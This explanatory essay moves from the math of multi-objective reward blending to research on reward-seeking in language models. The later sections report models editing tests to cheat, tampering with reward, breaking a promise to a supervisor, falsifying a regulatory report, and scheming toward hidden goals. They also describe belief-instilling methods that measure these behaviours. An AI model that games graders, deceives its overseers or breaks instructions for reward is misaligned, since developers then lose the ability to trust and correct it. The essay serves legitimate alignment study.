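Suitable weights exist exactly when no other policy earns more under every grader at once. If another policy did, it would also earn more under every blend. The converse follows from the minimax theorem used for worst-case planning, which gives

$$\min_w\max_{\pi'}\sum_z w_z\big[J_z(\pi')-J_z(\pi)\big]=\max_{\pi'}\min_z\big[J_z(\pi')-J_z(\pi)\big].$$

The left side is how far $\pi$ falls short of optimal under the blend that makes this shortfall smallest. The right side is the largest amount by which a policy $\pi'$ can improve on $\pi$ under every grader at once. It is never negative, since $\pi'$ could be $\pi$ itself. If no policy improves on $\pi$ under every grader, both sides are zero, and $\pi$ is optimal for the blend with the minimizing weights.

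The graph shows the same thing. The points that are better than $\pi$ under both graders form a quadrant above and to the right of $\pi$. If the reachable set doesn't overlap this quadrant, a straight line separates the quadrant from the set, and the line's direction gives the weights. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends upward and rightward without limit.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy earns at least as much under every grader and more under at least one. All Pareto optimal policies pass the test, but so do some wasteful ones. Suppose the assistant could also write slightly less cryptic code that earns (10, 3). The original specialist at (10, 0) is optimal if A has all the weight, even though it earns 3 fewer points from B. Requiring every weight to be positive excludes such cases. Grand-Clément proves that, with shared transitions, a policy is Pareto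 optimal exactly when it is optimal for some set of positive weights.

The proof derives the weights by maximizing the sum of the returns over all reachable points that are at least as good as $\pi$ under each grader. If $\pi$ is Pareto optimal, the only such point is its own. Linear programming duality then gives each grader a multiplier $\lambda_z\ge0$ such that $\pi$ maximizes $\sum_z(1+\lambda_z)J_z$ over all reachable points. In the original coding example, when $\lambda_B=0$, specializing for A is optimal only if $\lambda_A\ge4/3$. At $\lambda_A=4/3$, the weights are in the ratio 7 to 3, and specializing for A has the same weighted return as the compromise.

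If the label also affects the transitions, the answer can depend on whether the agent has memory. Grand-Clément gives an example with two labels, two actions and $\gamma=1/2$. Under the first label, action 1 earns 1 and ends the episode, while action 2 earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. Under the second label, action 2 earns 4 and ends the episode, while action 1 earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 at every step earns 0.67 under the first label and 2.67 under the second, or (0.67, 2.67). Among policies without memory, this is optimal for weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with memory can try action 1 and then action 2, which earns (1, 2), or use the reverse order, which earns (0.5, 4). Tossing a coin to choose the order earns (0.75, 3). This is better under both labels, so the memoryless policy is not optimal for any blend once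 policies with memory are allowed.

### The same theorem in statistics

This result goes back to Abraham Wald, who introduced statistical decision theory, and statisticians knew it long before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. In his setting, a statistician chooses a procedure for acting on data without knowing the true state of nature. The procedure's expected loss in each state is called its risk. States correspond to graders, and risks correspond to returns with the sign reversed. A procedure is admissible if no other does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. It is Bayes if it minimizes the average risk under some prior, which assigns a probability to each state.

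Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, summarize the finite case, in which every admissible procedure is Bayes and every procedure that is Bayes for a prior with no zero probabilities is admissible. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, describe the geometry, which is the same as for graders. Randomizing between procedures makes the set of risks convex, and a line that touches the set at an admissible procedure gives the prior.

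Theorems of this kind are called complete class theorems. A class of procedures is complete if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside, so a statistician can ignore the procedures outside it. Even a statistician who rejects priors therefore loses nothing by choosing only among procedures that are optimal under some prior. Choosing such a procedure doesn't imply believing the prior, since the statistician might have chosen it out of habit. Likewise, the weights that make a trained policy optimal may have played no part in producing it.

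The theorem does rule out some natural procedures. Polson and Zantedeschi consider predicting the next flip of a biased coin, where the penalty is minus the log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The obvious rule sets the probability of heads to the observed frequency of heads. After three heads in three flips, that probability is 1, so the penalty is infinite if the next flip is tails. This can happen for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule has infinite risk for all of them. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count gives 0.875 instead and always has finite risk, so the obvious rule is not optimal for any prior over these biases.

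Duanmu and Roy note that with infinitely many states, an admissible procedure need not be Bayes, although under some regularity conditions it is a limit of Bayes procedures. This problem does not arise with a finite list of graders whose scores are bounded.

### A compromise that no blend supports

Now suppose that compromising in the coding example earns only (4, 4). Neither specialty dominates it, since each earns 0 under one of the graders. But if $w$ is A's weight, the better specialty has a blended return of at least

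$$\max\{10w,\ 10(1-w)\}\ge5,$$

and compromising always has a blended return of 4. No weights make it optimal. Choosing between the two specialties with equal chances earns (5, 5), which is better under both graders. The minimax formula gives a gap of 1, and equal weights come closest to supporting the compromise.

The size of the gap is useful because training rarely reaches an exact optimum. When compromising earns (7, 7), a policy that earns (6.9, 6.9) also fails the test, but only by 0.1. It is reasonable to call that policy roughly optimal for a blend, but a policy with a gap of 1 on a 10-point scale needs another explanation.

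One explanation is that the agent can't randomize. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, study problems such as finding a route through a network, where half of one route and half of another don't make a route. They call a Pareto optimal solution supported if it is optimal for some strictly positive weights on the objectives, and unsupported if it isn't optimal for any weights, even when some may be zero. In these problems, unsupported solutions typically outnumber supported ones. The compromise at (4, 4) is unsupported if the assistant must always act the same way. It also has the best worst case of the three fixed actions, because it guarantees 4 while the specialties guarantee 0. The earlier result that a worst-case policy is optimal for the least favorable mixture assumed that the agent could randomize.

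This difference also explains an apparent disagreement in the research on reinforcement learning with several objectives. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) repeats a common warning that weighted sums find only part of the Pareto optimal set, but uses them anyway. It justifies this by proving that the set of returns is convex when all Markovian policies are allowed. Even so, the weights may not single out the desired policy. The mixture at (8.5, 3.5) is optimal only when A's weight is 0.7, and an optimizer given that weight could instead return either of the two policies in the mixture.

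Another explanation is that the agent values the scores differently from the graders. Suppose the assistant cares about the square root of each score because it dislikes risking a 0. The compromise at (4, 4) is then worth 2, and each specialty is worth about 3.16 under its own grader, so the compromise is optimal whenever A's weight is between 0.37 and 0.63. A policy that fails the test is therefore not optimal for any weighted average of these scores, but it may still be optimal for another reward function.

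### Many weights fit the same policy

A policy that is optimal for one blend is usually optimal for many different weights. The original compromise is optimal for any weight on A from 0.3 to 0.7, so a designer who cares twice as much about tests as about clarity would choose it, and so would a designer with the opposite priorities.

In *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Bachtler (2026) proves under mild conditions that the weights for which a given point is optimal form a closed convex set, which is empty for unsupported points. With two graders, this set is an interval. The intervals for the three original actions meet only at their ends, 0.3 and 0.7. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes how planners use this when they don't yet know the user's weights. They compute a convex coverage set in advance, which is a set of policies that contains an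 optimal one for every weighting. In this example, the set has three members.

We can often infer much more about the weights when a policy randomizes. Bachtler shows that a mixture of policies is optimal only for weights that make every policy in it optimal. So if an optimal assistant sometimes specializes for A and sometimes compromises, A's weight must be exactly 0.7. But the same variation could come from an entropy bonus or unfinished training, and then this inference would be wrong.

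Statisticians have the same difficulty recovering a prior from an estimator. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* explains that some admissible estimators are Bayes for only one prior, while others are Bayes for uncountably many.

Adding graders makes the test even easier to pass. The compromise at (4, 4) fails with only graders A and B. If a third grader gives it 10 and gives each specialty 0, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 make the compromise optimal, with a blended return of 5.2 compared with 4 for each specialty. Someone who chooses the graders after seeing the policy can make almost any policy pass.

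### Many reward functions fit the same policy

If any reward function is allowed, the question is trivial. Under a constant reward in episodes that never end, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal. Excluding constant rewards doesn't help much, because any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

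Less obvious changes also leave the optimal policies the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide learning. They proved that a designer can safely replace $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the potential $\Phi$ gives a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the first:

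$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

Suppose a coding assistant can write a plan before submitting its code. Give the state with a finished plan a potential of 5 and all other states a potential of 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. Writing the plan now earns a bonus of $0.9\times5=4.5$. Submitting on the next step incurs a penalty of 5, which discounts to 4.5 and cancels the bonus, so the shaping adds no net reason to plan. A bonus without the later penalty could lead the assistant to write and delete plans indefinitely. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also prove that potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes that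 preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

If each grader's reward is shaped with its own potential, the blend is shaped with the weighted average of those potentials, and the same policies are optimal for the same weights. Two lists of graders can therefore have very different rewards even though exactly the same policies are optimal for some blend of each.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much different kinds of behavior can reveal about an unknown reward function, even with unlimited data. Suppose an observer knows all the optimal actions in every state. A reward function $R$ fits this information if and only if some function $\Psi$ satisfies

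$$\mathbb E_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the optimal actions. One can choose any value $\Psi(s)$ for each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions to produce those values, and give the other actions any lower rewards. The observer learns which actions are best but not by how much. If compromising is the only optimal action in the coding example, mean rewards of 6, 4 and 7 fit this as well as −100, 6.99 and 7. An observer who sees only what an optimal agent does learns even less, because the rewards in states it never visits are almost unconstrained.

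An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more about its reward function. Suppose it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta\bar R}$, where $\bar R$ is the mean reward. With $\beta=1$ and a weight of 0.6 on A, the assistant specializes for A 26% of the time, specializes for B 3.5% of the time, and compromises 71% of the time. An observer can infer the differences in mean reward from the ratios of these probabilities. For problems with many steps, Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who knows $\beta$ can determine the reward function from this kind of behavior, up to shaping and one other kind of change.

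The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 for both outcomes has the same average as one that gives 5 for X and −3 for Y, so the agent's behavior in this environment cannot distinguish them. In a new environment where the action always leads to X, the first gives 1 and the second gives 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function that fits the old behavior perfectly can imply any expected reward wherever the transitions change.

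Skalse and colleagues point out that an application can tolerate this ambiguity if every reward function that fits leads to the same outcome. For example, whether A's weight is 0.4 or 0.6 makes no difference if the assistant only ever chooses among the original three actions, but it matters when the assistant faces new options.

### Predicting new choices

A researcher can use a blend of known graders to make predictions that an arbitrary reward function wouldn't allow. With two graders, there is one weight to estimate, and with 20 there are 19. The graders can also score actions that the policy has never been able to take. The researcher can therefore estimate the weights from some choices and test them on others.

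Suppose the same assistant faces three tasks, and the researcher knows what each option would earn under A and B:

| Options (return under A, return under B) | Choice | Weights on A that fit the choice |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), (0, 10) or (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| (10, 0), (0, 10) or (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| (8, 2) or (3, 6) | (8, 2) | 0.44 to 1 |

A single weight fits all three choices only if it is between 0.44 and 0.60. If the next task offers (9, 1) or (4, 3), then (9, 1) is optimal for every weight in this range. Choosing (4, 3) would require a weight of at most 0.29, so it would be evidence against a single blend. If the task instead offers (6, 3) or (2, 8), the optimal option changes at a weight of 0.56, so the blend doesn't predict which one the agent will choose, but either choice would narrow the range.

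The best tests are choices where other explanations predict something different. An agent that always picked the fixed option with the highest minimum score would also have compromised in the first two tasks. But it would have picked (3, 6) in the third, and it would pick (4, 3) over (9, 1) in the new one.

The weights have to stay the same from one task to the next. The earlier agent fails this requirement because it would give up 2 points from A to gain 2 from B, but not to gain 10 from B. The first choice fits any weight on A up to 0.5, and the second fits any weight from about 0.83 up. Each choice passes the existence test on its own, but no single weight fits both. If the researcher could choose new weights for every task, the blend would fit any series of Pareto optimal choices and predict almost nothing.

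Real policies also make mistakes, and a single mistake could leave no weights that fit. A researcher can allow for this by assuming choice probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta\bar R}$ and estimating $\beta$ along with the weight. In the three-action example, the probabilities of 26%, 3.5% and 71% give a weight of 0.6 and a $\beta$ of 1. But these two unknowns are estimated from only two probability ratios, so a wide range of other probabilities would also have fit some weight and $\beta$. A fourth action would make it possible to test the model. If that action earned (9, 3), its mean reward would be 6.6, and if the model is right, the assistant would choose it about 0.67 times as often as it compromises.

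The strictest test uses weights obtained independently of the policy's behavior. If a training run kept its effective weights constant, a researcher could calculate them from the training setup and predict the policy's choices before observing any. A correct prediction would be good evidence for the blend if substantially different weights would have led to a different prediction.

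## Blended objective, separate motives or guessing the grader

Finding weights that make a trained policy optimal doesn't explain why it behaves as it does. Suppose the coding assistant, trained with the test suite (A) active 60% of the time and the clarity reader (B) otherwise, usually compromises. At least four explanations fit this behavior:

- The assistant serves the blend. It values both passing tests and writing clearly, and it trades one for the other at a fixed rate whichever grader is active.
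- It has separate motives. Some prompts trigger a drive to pass tests, others trigger a drive to write clearly, and some trigger both.
- It guesses the grader. It forms a belief about what the current grader rewards and acts on that belief, which researchers call reward-seeking.
- It pursues the developers' intended goal, such as useful software. Useful code tends to pass tests and read well, so it also tends to score well.

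These explanations can overlap. A reward-seeker that can't tell which grader is active does best by maximizing the mean reward under its own beliefs. If it thinks A has probability 0.6, it compromises, just as an assistant that serves the blend would. If it later comes to believe that A has probability 0.9, it switches to cryptic code that passes every test, while the assistant that serves the blend still compromises.

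If an assistant's drive to pass tests and its drive to write clearly are both active on every task, with constant strengths, it makes the same trade-offs as an assistant with a single objective that blends the two. Separate motives lead to different behavior only if the context affects which motive is active or how strong it is.

### When the prompt gives the grader away

The averaging result doesn't apply when the prompt reveals which grader is active, as coding and chat prompts often do. The coding assistant can then earn 10 on every task by specializing, so training on such prompts discourages compromise.

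An assistant that specializes correctly on every prompt is still formally optimal for a blend, whatever the weights, because it never has to give up points from one grader to gain points from the other. We therefore can't tell from its behavior how it would trade tests against clarity, or why it specializes. The two kinds of prompt might trigger separate motives, or the assistant might work out the grader each time. The developers might even have wanted terse code for one kind of request and careful explanation for the other.

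If the prompt reveals only the kind of grader, the averaging result still applies to the remaining uncertainty. Prompts like these are the best place to look for a blended objective, provided the possible graders would reward different answers.

A researcher also can't assume the label is hidden just because the prompt doesn't mention it. Schoen, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that models seem to reason about kinds of tasks and their likely graders, without drawing a strict line between graded and ungraded tasks.

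### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when something changes:

| Explanation | The prompt reveals the grader | Beliefs about the grader change | Mixture weights change | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the blend | Compromises anyway | No change | No change until retraining, then a new trade-off on all tasks | Trades the same qualities at the same rate |
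| Separate motives | Specializes if the prompt triggers one motive | No change, unless the new belief triggers another motive | Retraining strengthens the motives that it rewards more often | Depends on which familiar context the environment resembles |
| Guesses the grader | Specializes | Follows the new belief | Changes as soon as it learns the new weights | Works out what a grader there would probably reward |
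| Intended goal | Changes only if the user's needs differ | Little change if the developers' wishes stay the same | No change | Does what the developers would want |

Suppose the developers lower A's probability from 0.6 to 0.2. On prompts that don't reveal the grader, specializing for B now has a mean reward of 8, compared with 7 for compromising. An assistant that serves the old blend keeps compromising until further training changes it. A reward-seeker that reads about the new probabilities starts specializing for B at once. If A's probability fell only to 0.4, neither would change, because compromising would still be best. Effective weights can also shift during a run without any announcement, in which case only training can change either assistant.

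Now suppose a bank that cares mostly about security starts using the assistant. If the assistant serves the blend, it still weighs passing tests against clarity and considers security only where it affects one of them. A reward-seeker guesses that a reviewer will check for security flaws and tries to satisfy the reviewer. An assistant that pursues the intended goal writes secure code whether or not anyone will check. If the assistant has separate motives, its behavior depends on whether the bank's requests look more like programming exercises or conversations.

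A reward-seeker is harder to predict when it sees no sign of a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this case as ambiguous but suggests that such an AI may well act as though it were still in training. Removing the grader from a task is therefore a weak test unless the AI also believes that nobody will score its work.

### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model of Mallen and Shlegeris gives reasons to expect some of these explanations more than others. It describes an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the AI's actions. Patterns that lead to highly rewarded actions gain influence during training. A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions the AI believes will lead to a particular outcome.

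Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent whose reward in each episode is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Both graders are active in every episode, so the agent doesn't have to guess which one applies. Several kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward. The agent might want reward itself, or it might want to pass tests and score well with the reward model, in the right proportions. It might also have a long-term goal and seek reward only to keep its influence until it can pursue that goal, which they call scheming.

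An agent with the intended goal gets less reward if the graders make mistakes. Suppose one of ten tests is wrong and fails correct code. An agent that wants correct code passes nine tests, while one that wants to pass tests can add a special case for the faulty test and pass all ten. If the reward model gives both programs a score of 8, their total rewards are 17 and 18, and training favors the special case.

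Mallen and Shlegeris call a set of separate motives a kludge. One reason to expect kludges is that each motive only has to earn reward in the contexts where it is active, so many drives qualify, including rote habits. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, an AI with one motive for each could earn almost the maximum reward. Context-specific habits are also fast, because the AI doesn't have to work out what the grader will reward.

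The main argument against kludges is that they do badly in new environments, where an AI may have no suitable habit but still know what would score well. Whenever this happens in training, reinforcement learning strengthens a more general motivation, such as reward-seeking. Language models similarly learn general patterns of text because these help with more passages than memorized ones do.

Both arguments depend on how varied the training is. They are also compatible, since a reward-seeker can rely on habits for speed and override them only when those habits would score badly. Quick, habitual behavior on familiar tasks is therefore poor evidence against reward-seeking.

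Training doesn't always produce the behavior that earns the most reward either. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the behaviors that would have earned more, so they stay closer to what they learned from text. This may favor the intended goal if the training text describes it clearly.

A common objection is that the behavioral selection model omits reflection. A capable AI could notice that its motives conflict and decide which ones to keep. The coding assistant might settle on a fixed trade-off between tests and clarity, even if no grader ever rewarded consistency. Mallen has since agreed that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that they might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. The objection is weaker for current AIs, which don't yet stay coherent over very long stretches of work, and the model is most useful for them.

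### Why diverse training may favor reward-seeking

A toy model makes the argument about varied training more precise. It sorts every attempt at a task into reward-seeking attempts, where the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on it, and all others. If $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, the expected reward is

$$pS+(1-p)L,$$

where $S$ is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts and $L$ is the average reward of the others. $L$ represents local skill, which the AI learns for one environment at a time. Each of the three quantities depends on its own adjustable parameter, and training changes the parameters to increase the expected reward. The parameter for $p$ rises at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(S-L)$, and the one for $L$ at a rate proportional to $(1-p)L(1-L)$. The result is a race, because reward-seeking stops spreading once local skill catches up with it.

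Now suppose there are $N$ similar environments, and that the tendency to seek reward transfers fully between them while local skill doesn't transfer at all. The parameter for $p$ then changes $N$ times as fast relative to local skill. In a simple case, reward-seeking always earns the full reward of 1, $p$ starts at 0.01, $L$ starts at 0.2, and training stops when the average reward reaches 0.99. Solving the equations gives:

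| Environments | Reward-seeking attempts at the end | Local skill at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.63 |

With one environment, the AI masters the task before reward-seeking can spread, but with 20, reward-seeking takes over while local skill is still mediocre. Reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts at about 11 environments, or about 109 if $p$ starts at 0.001 instead. In simulations where the environments differ from one another, reward-seeking also increases with diversity, if it helps on average and transfers well.

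This result depends largely on the model's assumptions. If local skill transferred as fully as reward-seeking in the simple case, adding environments would speed up both equally, and reward-seeking would stay at 1%. Real skills such as debugging do transfer. The model also assumes that local skill doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts, that transfer from different environments simply adds up, and that reasoning about the grader has no downside. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real training run, so the table illustrates a mechanism and doesn't predict how many environments a developer can safely use.

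### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If a model is reward-seeking, its behavior should change when its beliefs about the grader change, even if the task stays the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model on synthetic news articles, memos, papers and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe what each party wants but not how a model behaves, so they give the copies no behavior to imitate.

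Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of programs with list comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the developer, the difference is

$$R(G\text{ wants comprehensions},\,D\text{ wants loops})-R(G\text{ wants loops},\,D\text{ wants comprehensions}).$$

A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, calls this the grader gap. It is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the developer.

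Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test. They gave the two parties opposing preferences to avoid a problem they call belief transfer. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from them that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted comprehensions. A model that pursues the intended goal could likewise treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what its developers want. Stating that the developers want the opposite rules out this explanation for following the grader's preferences.

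The main experiments covered two more style choices: whether to use single or double quotes, and which of two ways to handle errors. The parties were the grader, the leadership, language model users, and a fictional European law that served as a control. For most results, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no, because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can't get much closer to it.

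A simple calculation shows what the gap measures. Suppose the grader's stated preference shifts the log-odds by $g$ in its direction and the developer's shifts them by $d$. If $b$ is the starting value, the two copies have log-odds of $b+g-d$ and $b-g+d$, and the gap is

$$2(g-d).$$

It therefore measures how much more the grader's preference counts than the developer's.

### The gap grew during o3's training

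Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every style choice and pair of parties, then tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, while the gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little. OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that reasoning about grading became more common during this training.

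The comparison with the other parties rules out only some explanations. Suppose later checkpoints absorb every document twice as strongly. Users and European law would still have about equal influence, so the gap between them would stay near zero. But if the grader already had more influence than users, the gap between those two would double. Højmark and colleagues separately examined whether better absorption of the documents or longer reasoning could explain the growth, and found that neither did so adequately. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that tempts the model to break a promise, but mixed on two other evaluations they examined closely.

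The most striking result came from the promise task, in which the model needs a certain tool to finish its coding work but must promise a supervisor not to use it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set stated the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
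|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both cases. A model that pursued its developers' wishes would have broken the promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished. A model with a fixed trade-off between honesty and finishing would have broken it about equally often in both cases. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

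Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing left its behavior mostly unchanged. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. One would expect this from a reward-seeker that already assumed coding tasks reward completion. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they discussed honesty so much.

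### Models with known motives

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they had some reason to know. Redwood Research had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, with comprehensions as the style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 86 for its cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply, which fits its larger increase.

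The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the cheating models learned something broader than a habit of editing test files. This is evidence against a narrow version of separate motives, in which training adds only that habit.

They also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favored the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points. But on the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average.

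Højmark and colleagues blame the failure on this version's training. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, separate checks showed that the preference for users was the least firmly learned of the three, and the training did move the gap toward users. These reasons are plausible, but the validation models were meant to provide cases where the right answer was known, so having to explain a failure this way makes the successes less convincing. The same team's later list of unsolved questions, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, acknowledges that each validation model tests only one yes-or-no question. It suggests building models with an adjustable motive, so that researchers could check the size of the gap as well as its direction.

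### What critics and the researchers doubt

The largest doubt is that training on the documents changes the model, while the conclusions are about the model before that training. The researchers did not compare the two versions on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so the documents might have had other effects. In a separate experiment that went wrong, they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would lose knowledge if it scored too high on a test, but it sometimes concluded that it had already lost the knowledge and performed badly for that reason.

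A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' forum post about the study, raises other points. The experiments examined the model's behavior, not its internal workings, and the researchers state that they hand-picked the published excerpts of its reasoning. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and such training might have given the developers' wishes more weight. A strict company policy on quotation marks is also an odd thing for a model to care about. The promise task partly addresses this last point because it involved a preference developers plausibly have.

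The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. In reply to another reader, the researchers said they expected more capable models to get better at recognizing false documents.

The results also don't show why a model seeks reward. It might seek a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to some later goal. The researchers suggest distinguishing these motives by changing what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing the grader. They think current models mostly seek reward for its own sake.

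### One guesser or several characters

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A large gap in coding doesn't imply one in ordinary conversation. A model might therefore have separate motives, one of which is to satisfy graders in coding tasks.

An Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), fits this description. Researchers trained a large model on 80 production training environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated tests, the model took harmful actions to get reward, including tampering with the reward. But it appeared aligned when nothing suggested a reward or grade, or when seeking reward and behaving well led to the same action.

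*RL creates split personas* builds on Anthropic's persona selection model to explain such results. That model treats a language model as an actor that can play many characters, including the assistant. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches the language model to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn reward in the current context. The character includes beliefs as well as values, so a language model might cheat on programming exercises and be honest in conversation without reasoning about what the grader rewards.

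The two accounts predict different behavior when the context stays the same and only the grader's preference changes. A character that cheats out of habit should keep cheating, while a reward-seeker should stop if it learns the grader now rewards honesty. The late o3 checkpoint behaved more like a reward-seeker on the promise task. A comment on *RL creates split personas* adds that split characters don't explain why models talk more about graders as training continues.

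Supporters could reply that the documents changed the context, which brought out another character. Schoen, who coauthored the grader-gap study, objects that it is unclear what would count against such a flexible explanation, since supporters can always add another split after seeing the result. A blended objective has the same weakness if its weights can change for every task.

Mixtures are also possible. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models have a fairly general drive to appear successful, along with more specific bad habits.

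### What a gap near zero would show

An assistant that serves a fixed blend should have a grader gap near zero if its objective doesn't depend on what the grader wants. But a gap near zero could also arise in several other ways. For example, the gap is $2(g-d)$, so it is zero whenever the grader and the developer have equal influence. It therefore can't distinguish a model strongly influenced by both from one that ignores both.

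Two more copies of the model would help. If both parties want comprehensions in one copy's documents and loops in the other's, the two copies' log-odds differ by $2(g+d)$. Adding the original gap cancels $d$ and leaves $4g$. This total is 0 for a model that ignores both parties and 4 for one that follows both with a strength of 1. Belief transfer could still inflate the estimate of $g$, because a model whose aim is to please its developers might treat the grader's wishes as further evidence of what the developers want.

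A zero gap can also mean that the documents didn't work. Models could often state a party's preference when asked but didn't recall it while coding. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results, so they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup.

Even a gap reliably measured at zero wouldn't favor a blend over separate motives, since neither requires the model to respond to a grader's stated preference. A zero gap would count against a strong form of the intended goal, because an assistant devoted to its developers' wishes should side with them and have a negative gap. A large positive gap would count against a fixed blend as an explanation of the model's motives, but the model could still maximize the mean reward whenever it had no information about which grader was active.

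A better test of the blend would change the assistant's beliefs about the mixture weights. One copy of the coding assistant could read that the test suite scores 90% of tasks, and the other that it scores 10%. On prompts that don't reveal the grader, if the assistant is a reward-seeker, the first copy would specialize for A and the second for B. If it serves the blend, both copies would compromise, but they might also compromise if it has separate motives. Familiar prompts that do reveal the grader would distinguish these last two cases, because an assistant with separate motives would specialize on them, while one that serves the blend would still compromise.
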